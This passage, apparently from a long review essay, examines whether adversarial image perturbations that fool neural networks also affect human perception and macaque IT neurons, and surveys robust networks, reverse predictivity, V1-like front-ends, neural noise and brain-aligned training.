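A user study in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) gives a rough guide, although it used high-resolution face photographs and another type of perturbation. Twenty-six volunteers compared each original with its perturbed copy and answered "first", "second" or "both the same". They were right 88% of the time when the perturbation was limited to 16 grey levels, and 35% when it was limited to 4. Even at the lower limit, they may have noticed some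 of the changes. The study equates 35% with guessing among three answers, but one picture was always perturbed, so anyone who saw no difference and said so would have scored zero.

### Why a small bias is not a changed percept

A choice between two versions of a photograph can reveal a difference far too weak to change what either version appears to show. Suppose that a person's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1. If one of two omelettes is more cat-like by an amount d, the person will choose it with probability

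Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 52% requires a d of only 0.07.

Now suppose the person sees a single picture of an omelette and must say whether it shows an omelette or a cat. If the impression it gives is, on average, 3 standard deviations on the omelette side of the boundary, the person will call it a cat 0.13% of the time. Making it more cat-like by 0.07 standard deviations raises this to 0.17%. The same change therefore measurably biases the comparison but barely affects what the person calls the picture.

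Consistent with this account, people made relatively few errors when they classified single perturbed images, even with perturbations of up to 16 grey levels. Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. A classifier's output can't reflect this distinction because the classifier must always choose one of its labels.

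The same perturbations often change a network's label. In the formula, the network's 85.3% corresponds to a d of about 1.5, roughly 20 times the human value. The comparison is loose because a network always gives the same answer to a given image, so its "noise" is variation between images.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked which networks' perturbations affect people most. They compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which use self-attention to combine information from distant parts of a picture. Both types learned from the same images and had similar ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%).

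In a version of the cat-or-truck task with about 381 participants, people made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time with perturbations from convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from self-attention networks, a difference that was not statistically reliable. In a more sensitive, direct comparison, the experimenters perturbed the same photograph towards the same category with each type of network, with a limit of 16 grey levels (at most ε = 24), and asked 396 people which version looked more like that category. People chose the self-attention version 60% to 63% of the time, a bias of 0.91 standard deviations.

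The two sets of images had similar brightness and contrast, but the self-attention perturbations contained more edges. People also tended to prefer whichever perturbation had the stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16). Vision transformers are wired less like the visual cortex than convolutional networks are, so a similar architecture can't be the main reason why perturbations transfer to people. A simpler explanation, which requires no sensitivity to invisible patterns, is that the transformers' perturbations changed outlines that people could see at 16 grey levels.

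### Robust networks can change the reported object

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations from standard and robust networks at equal L2 sizes in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed 119 online participants each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise mask afterwards, and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. They focused on perturbations up to ε = 30, which would change each pixel value by about 20 grey levels if spread evenly. The L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

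Random noise of ε = 30 barely affects people's judgments. According to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the supplement to the published version of the work, people's error rate was 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% on unaltered photographs. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 also had only a weak effect. But when the perturbations came from a ResNet-50 trained with ε = 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

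Changes made with the robust network could also steer people towards a chosen category. At ε = 30, people picked the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made with the standard network, or by blending in a photograph from the intended category, had no such effect, so the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. Yuan and colleagues had likewise found that images made with standard classifiers rarely affected people's choices, even when the changes were large.

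Perturbations from a network adversarially trained with ε = 1 affected people less than those from a network trained with ε = 3. Perturbations from a network trained with ε = 10 also steered people well, but disrupted their answers less at a given size. A perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as it affected a second robust network, trained from a different random start. This factor of two is probably an overestimate, because the search used gradients from a similar network but had none from the human visual system.

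At ε = 20, the effect was about as strong when people viewed the picture for 800 milliseconds as when they viewed it for 100. This result is more likely if the perturbation added visible parts of another animal to the picture than if it exploited a brief lapse in processing.

Whether these people were fooled is therefore debatable. A picture of a dog with enough bird-like detail may no longer be a picture of a dog. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found this problem in a standard test of network robustness. Three people classified 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals. The researchers estimated from their answers that human accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, because some attacks produce images that no longer fit their original labels.

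Robust networks can also make a picture easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (*L-WISE*, 2024) perturbed animal photographs towards their correct category and asked people to choose among 16 animals. Accuracy rose as the perturbation grew to ε = 10 and 20. Three ordinary image-enhancement methods did not improve accuracy, although they changed the pictures more, by average lengths of 26, 43 and 106.

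Talbot and colleagues then used such pictures to teach people unfamiliar categories. In a task with four kinds of moth, they began with easy photographs, enhanced by up to ε = 8, and reduced the enhancement as training went on. The learners later did better than a control group on unaltered photographs. Across moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, learners' test accuracy exceeded chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than in the control groups. The benefit came from image selection and enhancement together, so it doesn't measure the effect of the perturbations alone. In one kind of moth, the enhancement visibly enlarged the distinctive wing spots.

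#### Reconciling the results for standard networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found no targeted effect from a standard network at ε = 30, while Veerabadran and colleagues found one at ε = 3 or less. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this conflict. When people choose among nine categories, the original object is usually obvious, so a shift of 0.07 standard deviations would change almost no answers. Comparing two versions of an image removes the original object's influence, which makes the shift detectable.

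The perturbations also differed. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked one standard network. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six at once, and at each step of the search they randomly rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrank it by up to half and moved it sideways by up to a quarter of its width. Crawford and colleagues found that patterns that work on only one network rarely still work after even small changes of this kind.

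The human data concern patterns that affect several standard networks and remain effective after the picture is moved or resized. A pattern optimised to drive one penultimate unit of one ResNet-50 need not have either property, so the human data are less relevant to individual units than they first appear.

### Shared features, visible parts and the demands of the task

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle regularities in natural images. The cat-or-truck experiment supports this, because the perturbations must carry some information about their targets that people can use. But the experiment does not show that people rely on non-robust features. A small perturbation also shifts robust features slightly, as Goh pointed out for the wrong-label experiment, and a sensitive enough comparison would detect that.

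In the earlier example with a robust feature A and a fragile feature B, a small change in A is enough to move an observer's choices above chance. The most effective perturbation against the best classifier acts almost entirely on B, but at ε = 0.5 it also raises A by 0.02. A picture with this perturbation and one with its reverse therefore differ in A by 0.04, whereas A has a standard deviation of 5 over photographs. An observer who ignored B, and whose judgments of A varied with a standard deviation of 0.6, would still choose the predicted picture 52% of the time.

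The idea that perturbations contain faint visible parts of the target therefore overlaps with the idea of shared features. If some non-robust features are small parts of visible objects, as Springer and colleagues argued, a network may react strongly to a trace of such a part and a person only weakly. Several findings fit this account:

- People preferred perturbations with stronger edges.
- The human bias grew with the size of the perturbation.
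- Robust networks, whose perturbations contain recognisable parts of objects, affected people most.

This account fits less well for perturbations of 2 grey levels, where no one has identified which part of the perturbation is visible. Experimenters could test it there by removing from each perturbation whatever changes a robust network's responses, then repeating the comparison of two versions. If the bias persisted, people would probably be using some of the fragile patterns as well.

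Evidence from entirely generated images also suggests a partial overlap. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that were ambiguous to networks, for example because one network classified an image as a 3 and another as a 7. They collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. But a standard VGG network barely predicted which images would divide people most (a rank correlation of 0.08) until further training on human answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

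A perturbation that works on both people and a network does not prove that they categorize images in the same way. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found that robust networks predicted human choices at about chance on images designed to make the networks disagree.

Task demands account for much of the agreement that Zhou and Firestone found, since it nearly disappeared when Dujmović and colleagues offered more plausible wrong labels. These demands may also have influenced the experiments with two versions of a photograph. Veerabadran and colleagues told participants that their answers would be compared with a machine's, which could encourage them to search for faint traces they would normally ignore. This would help explain why the bias appears in that task and not in ordinary naming, but it would not explain the direction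 of the bias, because an instruction to look for a cat does not indicate which of two omelette photographs to choose.

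## Network units that IT activity cannot predict

Experimenters can also look for network units with no counterpart in IT by showing the same unperturbed photographs to a monkey and a network, then trying to predict each unit's activation from the recorded neurons. Most comparisons instead predict the neurons from the network's units, and a network can score well on such comparisons even if many of its units resemble nothing in IT.

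### Three units and one neuron

Suppose three properties of photographs, p, q and s, vary independently, each with variance 1. A neuron's response equals p. In the network, unit 1 equals p, unit 2 equals p + q, and unit 3 equals s, which might be a faint pattern in the background.

An encoding model of the neuron would give the units weights of 1, 0 and 0 and predict the response perfectly. Forward predictivity, the share of neural variance that the units explain, is therefore 100%. Reverse predictivity, the share of a unit's variance that the neurons explain, is 100% for unit 1, 50% for unit 2 and zero for unit 3, an average of 50%. Adding a thousand more units like unit 3 would leave forward predictivity at 100% and bring the average reverse predictivity close to zero.

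Encoding models fitted to real brain data can also predict brain activity without some of the network's units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports a test of this with human brain scans. The researchers removed every unit that responded selectively to a category and refitted their encoding models, then fitted models using only the selective units. They concluded that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain regions that prefer faces, bodies or scenes.

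### From neurons to units

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used IT responses to predict the activation of each network unit. The images showed ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, on natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier conference summary, reports that the recordings covered 288 IT sites in two macaques and 1,320 images.

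Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that IT activity could not predict. By contrast, predictions between the neurons of two monkeys were about equally accurate in both directions. Muzellec and Kar take this to confirm that the asymmetry between networks and IT is a real mismatch.

Noise affects the responses being predicted in the forward direction and the predictors in the reverse direction, where the unit's activation is exact. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) corrects for this noise by dividing the correlation between predicted and actual values by the geometric mean of their reliabilities, then squaring the result. Reliability is the agreement between two halves of the repeated showings. If a prediction with a reliability of 0.81 correlates at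 0.6 with a unit, whose reliability is 1, the corrected correlation is 0.6/√(0.81 × 1) = 0.67, and the explained variance rises from 36% to 44%.

This correction rescales the score but cannot recover information lost in noise. If IT encodes a faint pattern weakly, the pattern may change firing rates by less than they vary between showings of the same image, and it will then contribute little to the regression's predictions.

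Reverse predictivity seems to depend little on the monkeys' task. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) compared 38 networks with IT recordings made while two monkeys either viewed images passively or told objects apart. Forward predictivity was higher for passive viewing, but reverse predictivity did not differ reliably between the two conditions (p = 0.577).

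### Common units, unique units and behaviour

Muzellec and Kar call the units that share their responses with IT "common" and those that do not "unique". They report that common units are more relevant to behaviour. In the conference summary, they compared the 10% of units that IT activity predicted best with the 10% it predicted worst. The best-predicted units more accurately predicted how well people and macaques told objects apart. The asymmetry itself appeared in AlexNet, Inception-v3, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

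A percentile cutoff labels the least-predicted 10% of units in any network "unique", even if IT activity predicts the whole network almost perfectly. The link to behaviour is partly to be expected, because recognition depends on IT and the best-predicted units are the ones that correlate with IT activity.

The same link between predictability and behaviour appears among IT neurons. Muzellec and Kar ranked one monkey's IT neurons by how well another monkey's IT predicted them, and the best-predicted neurons were also better at predicting human behaviour. Some IT neurons are therefore harder to predict than others, so a low score alone does not show that a network unit is unlike neurons in the brain.

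### Could too few recording sites explain the asymmetry?

A few hundred sites are a tiny sample of IT. This limits the reverse regression more than the forward one, because the reverse regression can use only the neurons near an electrode, while the forward regression can use every unit in a layer.

Suppose that IT responses vary along 1,000 independent dimensions of equal strength, and that each of a network's 2,048 units is a random mixture of those dimensions. The network and IT would then encode the same information. With noise-free recordings and enough images, the units would predict every IT site perfectly. But 288 recorded sites span only 288 of the 1,000 dimensions, so they would explain only about 29% of a typical unit's variance. If two monkeys had 288 recorded sites each, each monkey's sites would also explain about 29% of the variance in the other's. Prediction would therefore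 be asymmetric between network and IT but symmetric between monkeys, even though IT contains all the information in the network.

Symmetry between monkeys is therefore weak evidence on its own. Comparing how accurate the predictions are is more informative. If one monkey's sites predict another monkey's sites much better than they predict network units, the small sample cannot be the whole explanation. In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar says that the failure to predict many of a network's internal features does not arise between one brain and another, which suggests that sample size is not the only cause.

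Even this comparison favours the neurons somewhat. The recorded sites give reliable signals that each combine several neurons, and they tend to lie in similar parts of IT in each animal, so a typical site is probably easier to predict from another monkey than a randomly chosen single neuron. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues argue for predicting in both directions, and also name the sampling of neurons as a possible problem for predictions from brain to model.

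The behavioural results provide a separate argument against the sampling explanation. If the poorly predicted units reflected IT activity that the electrodes had missed, they should be about as useful as the others for predicting behaviour, but they were less useful. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the missed activity might not help to tell ten kinds of object apart.

A simulation could calibrate the control. Experimenters would treat a retrained copy of a network as the "monkey", sample 288 of its units, add realistic noise, and use these responses to predict the original network's units. This would show how high reverse predictivity could be for a brain that matched the network as closely as a retrained copy does. Plotting reverse predictivity against the number of recorded sites would also help. If it is still rising steeply at 288 sites, the low scores are weak evidence about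 IT as a whole.

#### Thresholds

Linear regression can also underestimate the match. Thobani and colleagues trained networks of the same design from different random starts and used linear maps to predict one network's units from another's. In the middle layers, the networks matched closely before the activation function, which suppresses negative values, but the predictions were only moderately accurate after it.

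The effect can be large for a unit that responds to few images. Suppose a site's response follows a unit's input exactly, the input is normally distributed, and the unit outputs only the part of its input above a threshold. A linear map from the site to the unit explains 73% of the unit's variance when the threshold is at the mean, but only 9% when the threshold is two standard deviations higher and the unit responds to about 2% of images. Neurons have thresholds too, so the monkey-to-monkey control accounts for part of this problem, but a site that combines the activity of several neurons is rarely silent for 98% of photographs.

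### Concentrating a network's variance

*Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, the summary of a later talk, reports that larger networks and networks optimised for a single task had higher forward but lower reverse predictivity, and that training with several behaviourally meaningful objectives improved both. Kostousov and colleagues instead changed how a network's variance is spread over its dimensions.

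A layer's activity over many images has principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. In many networks, the share of variance in the i-th component falls roughly as

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

A larger α concentrates the variance in the first few components. The effective dimensionality, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², is the number of equally strong components that would give the same concentration. If 40 components followed the rule exactly, the effective dimensionality would be about 33 for α = 0.4 and 5 for α = 1.4.

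Kostousov and colleagues trained ResNet-50s by contrastive learning on 100 images from each ImageNet category. They added a penalty that pushed α towards a chosen value in one layer of the last stage. They then compared that layer with 168 IT sites, using responses to 3,200 images, averaged over 50 showings of each image.

Reverse predictivity rose from 12% without the penalty to 29% in the group with the largest α, between 1.2 and 1.6. The gain was spread across the units. The harmonic mean of forward and reverse predictivity rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss of forward predictivity modest, but these figures imply that it fell from roughly 45% or more to near 33%.

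Reverse predictivity can rise without the units becoming more like neurons. In the three-unit example, deleting units 2 and 3 would raise the average from 50% to 100% without changing the remaining unit. Concentrating the variance may raise the score in a similar way, by suppressing dimensions that IT does not share. The fall in forward predictivity suggests that the penalty also removed some information that had helped predict IT.

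Reverse predictivity also depends on factors other than α. Networks trained with the penalty had lower reverse predictivity than the ordinary network when their α was about the same. Scores kept rising as α increased beyond 1, the value earlier researchers reported for visual cortex, so matching the cortex's spectrum cannot explain the gain. The experiment used one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings.

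### Dimensions that many networks share

Another way to find what is peculiar to a network is to compare it with other networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compares 162 of them. For each network, the researchers took the similarities between penultimate-layer responses to different photographs and broke them down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more, and might be high for food, for example, or for red things. The researchers then paired the dimensions of every two networks as well as possible, and scored each dimension by how closely it matched its partners in all the other networks.

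For each of 1,059 dimensions, volunteers examined the photographs with the highest values. They found no visual or conceptual theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. The shared dimensions mostly grouped photographs by the kind of object they showed.

The researchers then split each network's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half, and used each half to predict IT activity. The more shared half predicted it significantly better. It was also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, with 42% accuracy against 37% for the less shared half and 33% for guessing. Across whole networks, the average score had a correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of IT predictions. Further training on human similarity judgments raised the score in eight of nine networks.

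On average, removing a less shared dimension changed a network's pattern of similarities about as much as removing a shared one. A large part of what a network represents can therefore be specific to that network and relatively unhelpful for predicting IT, which fits the low reverse predictivity of many units. But all these predictions were of brain activity from network activity, so they do not show whether IT activity could predict the less shared dimensions. The dimensions also summarise whole layers, and the method cannot recover features in superposition.

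### Are these the units that faint patterns drive?

The units that IT cannot predict might be the ones that respond to non-robust features, because both kinds of unit seem to depend on something that primates do not use. Dimensions peculiar to one network also resemble the perturbations that fool only one network. Reverse predictivity is a poor test of this idea, however, because it depends on how units vary over ordinary photographs.

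In the earlier example with a robust feature A and a fragile feature B, suppose that IT encodes only A. Both features predict the label, so they correlate across photographs, at 0.48. IT activity would therefore explain 23% of the variance of a unit that computes B alone, although changing B would not affect IT at all. For the mixed unit A/5 + B/0.5, IT activity would explain 74%, well above the 45% that Kostousov and colleagues found for common units in their group with the largest α. Yet the most effective perturbation still moves this unit almost entirely through B, so a common unit can be very fragile.

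A unique unit can also be robust. It might respond to a background texture or some other clearly visible property that the recorded sites do not encode.

Results from contrastive networks, which are trained without labels, are also evidence against simply equating the unpredictable units with non-robust features. Muzellec and Kar found the asymmetry particularly pronounced in these networks, which is why Kostousov and colleagues chose contrastive learning. The asymmetry should be weaker there if the unpredictable units mainly carried faint patterns that predict labels. Contrastive networks may have fragile features of their own, as Li, Wang and colleagues found, so this does not rule out a link with fragility in general.

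Muzellec and Kar list adversarial robustness among the influences on reverse predictivity, along with feature dimensionality and the training objective, but this evidence is about whole networks. If a robust network's average score differs from a standard one's, the difference could come from the most fragile units, a small shift in all units, or a change in dimensionality unrelated to faint patterns. The finding that robust networks steer IT better than standard ones also concerns weighted sums of many units.

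To connect the two properties, experimenters would have to measure both in the same units. Without new recordings, they could first check whether units with low reverse predictivity have higher normalised sensitivity. A more direct test would be to fit the map from IT to each unit on clean photographs, show a monkey images perturbed to drive that unit, and apply the map to the recorded responses. If the unit's activation rose by several standard deviations while the activation predicted from IT did not change, the unit would have responded to something that the recorded sites did not. Comparing common and unique units would show whether the unique ones are more often driven by such perturbations.

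## What could make primate vision less sensitive to these patterns

Standard networks and monkeys differ in so many ways that recordings alone can't show which difference makes IT sites less sensitive than standard units. So experimenters have added properties of the primate visual system to a network and tested whether it became more robust. They mostly measured the accuracy of the network's labels rather than the sensitivity of its units, so the results are only indirect evidence about IT.

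### A fixed model of V1

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, started from a correlation. Among 30 networks, the ones that better predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons also kept more of their accuracy under tiny perturbations (r = 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks). To test whether V1-like processing causes robustness, they replaced the first block of a ResNet-50 with a model of V1 whose weights stayed fixed during training. It works in three stages:

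1. Gabor filters, which are small patches of grating that fade out at the edges, cover the image. Their orientations, sizes and spatial frequencies follow the distributions measured in primate V1.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond when light and dark stripes line up with the filter. The others imitate complex cells, which respond to the same stripes whatever their exact position.
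3. Each response receives random noise with a variance equal to its mean, which is roughly how the spike counts of V1 neurons vary.

The rest of the network learned from labelled ImageNet photographs in the usual way.

| Network | Unaltered images | White-box attacks | Common corruptions, such as blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
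| ResNet-50 with the V1 model | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The V1 model gave almost as much protection as adversarial training and lost much less accuracy on unaltered images. But the attacks were very weak, with L2 limits from 0.15 to 0.6. A perturbation of 0.6, if spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 0.4 of a grey level, which is far smaller than most of the perturbations tested on IT. Larger perturbations eventually reduced the V1 network's accuracy to zero. The comparison at these small sizes also favours the V1 model, because the adversarially trained network was trained to resist changes of up to 4 grey levels.

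Dapello and colleagues then removed or altered one component at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Component removed or altered | White-box attacks | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −30.6 | +2.6 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| High-frequency filters | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Low-frequency filters | −1.6 | +0.1 |
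| Measured distribution of filter properties | +0.4 | −0.5 |

Without noise, the V1 model was about 20.5% accurate under attack, only 4 points better than the standard network. Adding noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the V1 model's total gain, averaged over attacks and corruptions. The filters and the noise therefore work together. Removing the high-frequency filters made the model slightly less robust, so V1 does not seem to protect the network by discarding fine detail.

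The reliance on noise also makes the size of the gain uncertain. Some defences only appear to work because they make the gradient misleading, so the search misses damaging perturbations. This is called gradient masking, and random noise is well known to cause it. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper, Hoak, Li and McDaniel left out seven networks with the V1 model because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. They suggest that the earlier work may have overestimated the networks' robustness.

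Dapello and colleagues anticipated that the noise could make gradients misleading, so they averaged ten gradient samples at every step of the search. They also switched the noise off during the attack, and the network kept more than half of its gain. Some of the improvement therefore seems real, but it is unknown how much would remain under a stronger set of attacks.

Hoak and colleagues also found a much weaker link between robustness and similarity to the brain. Across 144 networks, the average score on tests against neural recordings explained at most 9% of the variance in robust accuracy. The earlier correlation of 0.85 corresponds to 72%, but it concerns V1 alone, while the average score covers several visual areas. Kong and colleagues provide further support for the link with V1, finding that adversarial training makes networks better at predicting V1 responses. So robustness and a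 V1-like early stage tend to occur together, whether experimenters build in the V1-like stage or train the network to be robust.

### Noise and what later layers learn

Neural noise alone cannot explain the stability of IT sites, because experimenters average it out. If a site responds linearly to small changes and its noise averages to zero, a perturbation changes its mean response by the same amount however noisy the individual responses are. Noise could still matter by changing what the visual system learns. The test with the noise switched off supports this, since most of the benefit remained in the trained weights.

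The earlier example with a robust feature A and a fragile feature B shows how this could happen. Suppose random noise with a variance of 0.5 disturbs both values during training. The variance of A rises only from 16 to 16.5, but that of B rises from 0.09 to 0.59, so the best classifier for the noisy data gives B much less weight. Tested without noise, this classifier is 86% accurate on unaltered images and 73% accurate at ε = 0.5, compared with 94% and 53% for the classifier trained without noise. Adversarial training gave 85% and 74%. Adding noise only to B would produce nearly the same classifier with half the total noise, so it could help if a system's noise were concentrated in its fragile directions.

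In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a small network that classifies 28 × 28-pixel pictures of clothing. They recorded how attacks changed the activations of one layer, and generated random noise that varied most in the same directions. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the later layers with this noise present, using unaltered pictures.

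At an attack strength of 0.10 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), adding this structured noise to the second convolutional layer gave 54% accuracy. Noise with the right strength for each unit but no correlations between units gave 37%, and equal, uncorrelated noise gave 26%. Structured noise had no advantage in the first layer, where the accuracies were 49%, 56% and 50%, in the same order.

A brain could not learn its noise structure from adversarial attacks, because it never encounters them. But Preble and colleagues got comparable protection when they derived the structure from pictures with ordinary random noise. At an attack strength of 0.04, accuracy was 69% with this structure and 72% with the one derived from the attack itself. At 0.18, the figures were 33% and 25%. Structure derived from most other everyday changes, such as blur, gave little or no protection.

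Stronger noise lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. Structured noise also had a much smaller advantage against an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking may again explain part of the result. The experiment makes it plausible that correlated noise helps a network learn robustly, but doesn't show that the noise in primate cortex has the right structure. Dapello (2022), in *Towards an Artificial Visual System More Like the Primate Visual System*, reports that noise also made networks for recognising spoken words more robust, so the idea may extend beyond vision.

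### Training late layers to match the brain

The protection might instead come from the way IT represents objects. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from the IT cortex of six macaques, then trained networks both to recognise objects and to make the activity of one late layer resemble the recorded activity. That layer also came to resemble IT activity in monkeys whose data they had not used in training. Networks that matched IT more closely were also more robust and made errors more like those of people.

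Dapello and colleagues again used tiny attacks, changing each value by at most a quarter of a grey level. Stronger attacks still fooled the networks. DiCarlo, who led the work, told MIT News that the same is true of people (*When computer vision works more like a brain*).

A more telling limit is that the gains in robustness did not extend to kinds of object missing from the IT recordings. If the networks had learned a general way of ignoring faint patterns, it should have helped with new objects too. They may instead have learned which features IT uses for the particular objects the monkeys saw. The researchers call for larger sets of recordings, which could settle whether networks can learn a more general method from IT.

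#### Which stage of the visual pathway helps most?

Shao and colleagues analysed the frequency preferences of brain-aligned networks from *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Each was a ResNet-18 whose penultimate layer was trained to match one area of the human ventral stream, using responses predicted by a model of that area. Shao and colleagues report that robustness increased steadily as the matched area moved from V1 to the temporal-occipital area, near the end of the pathway. Networks matched to random signals, or to brain responses paired with the wrong pictures, did not show this improvement. In *Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness* (2025), Shao concludes that robustness comes from the transformation along the whole pathway rather than from any one region.

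That conclusion depends on which layer of the network the brain data are applied to. The penultimate layer suits data from late visual areas better than data from V1, which represents edges and gratings. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which V1 data helped a network when applied to an early layer and made it worse when applied to later ones. The mismatch between V1 data and a late layer may partly explain the V1-guided network's low robustness.

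Jain and colleagues used macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT to match each area to its own stage of a small network. They tested 19 common corruptions of CIFAR-100 pictures rather than adversarial perturbations. With the alignment method that earlier researchers had favoured, matching all three areas did not reliably improve performance on any corruption, and matching IT alone helped with two. A different method improved performance on four: contrast, saturation, fog and frost.

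Shuffling the brain data so that responses no longer matched their pictures lowered robustness with both methods. For the first method, this shows only that wrong data do harm, because correct data had not reliably improved on a network trained without brain data. With the second method, the network also did better than its shuffled control on contrast, fog and frost, which is better evidence that the content of the recordings mattered. The network's failures show that the benefit depends heavily on the network, the images and the method of alignment, but they do not overturn the results with IT data, because this network was shallow and only about 45% accurate on unaltered pictures.

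#### What the late areas might contribute

A change in preferred spatial frequencies does not seem to explain the robustness gained from late areas, because training networks directly to favour those frequencies gave little or none. Shao and colleagues add that such training brought most of the networks no closer to human brain activity. They suggest a geometric explanation. The responses an object produces as it moves or the light changes form a region in the space of possible responses. Along the ventral stream, these regions may become more compact and easier to separate with a weighted sum. A small perturbation would then be less likely to push a response across the boundary between regions, even if no single neuron responded to an especially robust feature.

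In support, Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks given only the coarse geometry of human brain responses showed the same pattern of robustness gains. It is unclear which aspect of the geometry matters. Such explanations also concern the neural population as a whole, so they are better suited to explaining stable perception than the lower sensitivity of individual IT sites.

### Robust networks still categorise differently

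Even a method that made networks fully robust might not make them see as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images designed to make robust networks disagree. They used two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 4 grey levels.

1. Pick two of the networks and two of eight categories, such as "lion" and "race car".
2. Use a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, to make a candidate image.
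3. Adjust the generator's inputs until one network confidently answers "lion" and the other "race car".
4. Show the image to ten people and ask which of the two categories it belongs to.

The 60 participants judged 1,008 such images. Each network matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to target it. The other participants' majority choice matched those same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people put in the same category, or when people said they were certain.

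All four networks scored near 50%, so none stood out. Their average would have been about 50% whatever people chose, because the two targeted networks always gave opposite answers and each human choice agreed with exactly one of them. If one network had placed its category boundaries where people do, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed the 86% figure by simulation.

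The images not aimed at the tested network give a fairer measure of the general mismatch between networks and people. On these images, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average. Pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, and pairs of the 17 networks did so 67.2% of the time. Robust networks therefore often agree with people, but less often than people agree with one another. The images still came from a search for disagreement between robust networks, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

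Adversarial training does not prevent these disagreements because it controls a network's answers only close to its training images. A limit of 4 grey levels allows an L2 length of at most 6.1, less than a twentieth of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. The search could use images from anywhere in the space between photographs, where the training objective does not specify the boundary between "lion" and "race car", although people often agree on it. Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree more closely with people.

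Robustness alone also doesn't make a network respond like IT neurons. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. The monkeys looked at different points in each photograph, which gave a map of the parts that excited the neurons. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the responses worse, and adversarial training made no difference. The best-matching units of a robust ResNet-50 often responded strongly to the background, while the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces.

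Linsley and colleagues improved the match by training six networks, without changing their architectures, to make their gradients resemble maps of what people find important for recognition. Volunteers had made these maps by marking the important parts of about 200,000 photographs. The maps indicate which parts of a picture should affect the answer. Robust networks seem to lack this information, since adversarial training limits how much a small change can affect the answer. However, Linsley and colleagues tested predictions on photographs, so it is unknown whether these networks are most sensitive to the same perturbations as IT.

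### Three readings of the difference

None of these interventions shows what the faint patterns are. One interpretation is that they are real regularities in the visible world that primates cannot use or do not need. The main evidence for this is that networks trained on wrongly labelled images can then recognise ordinary photographs.

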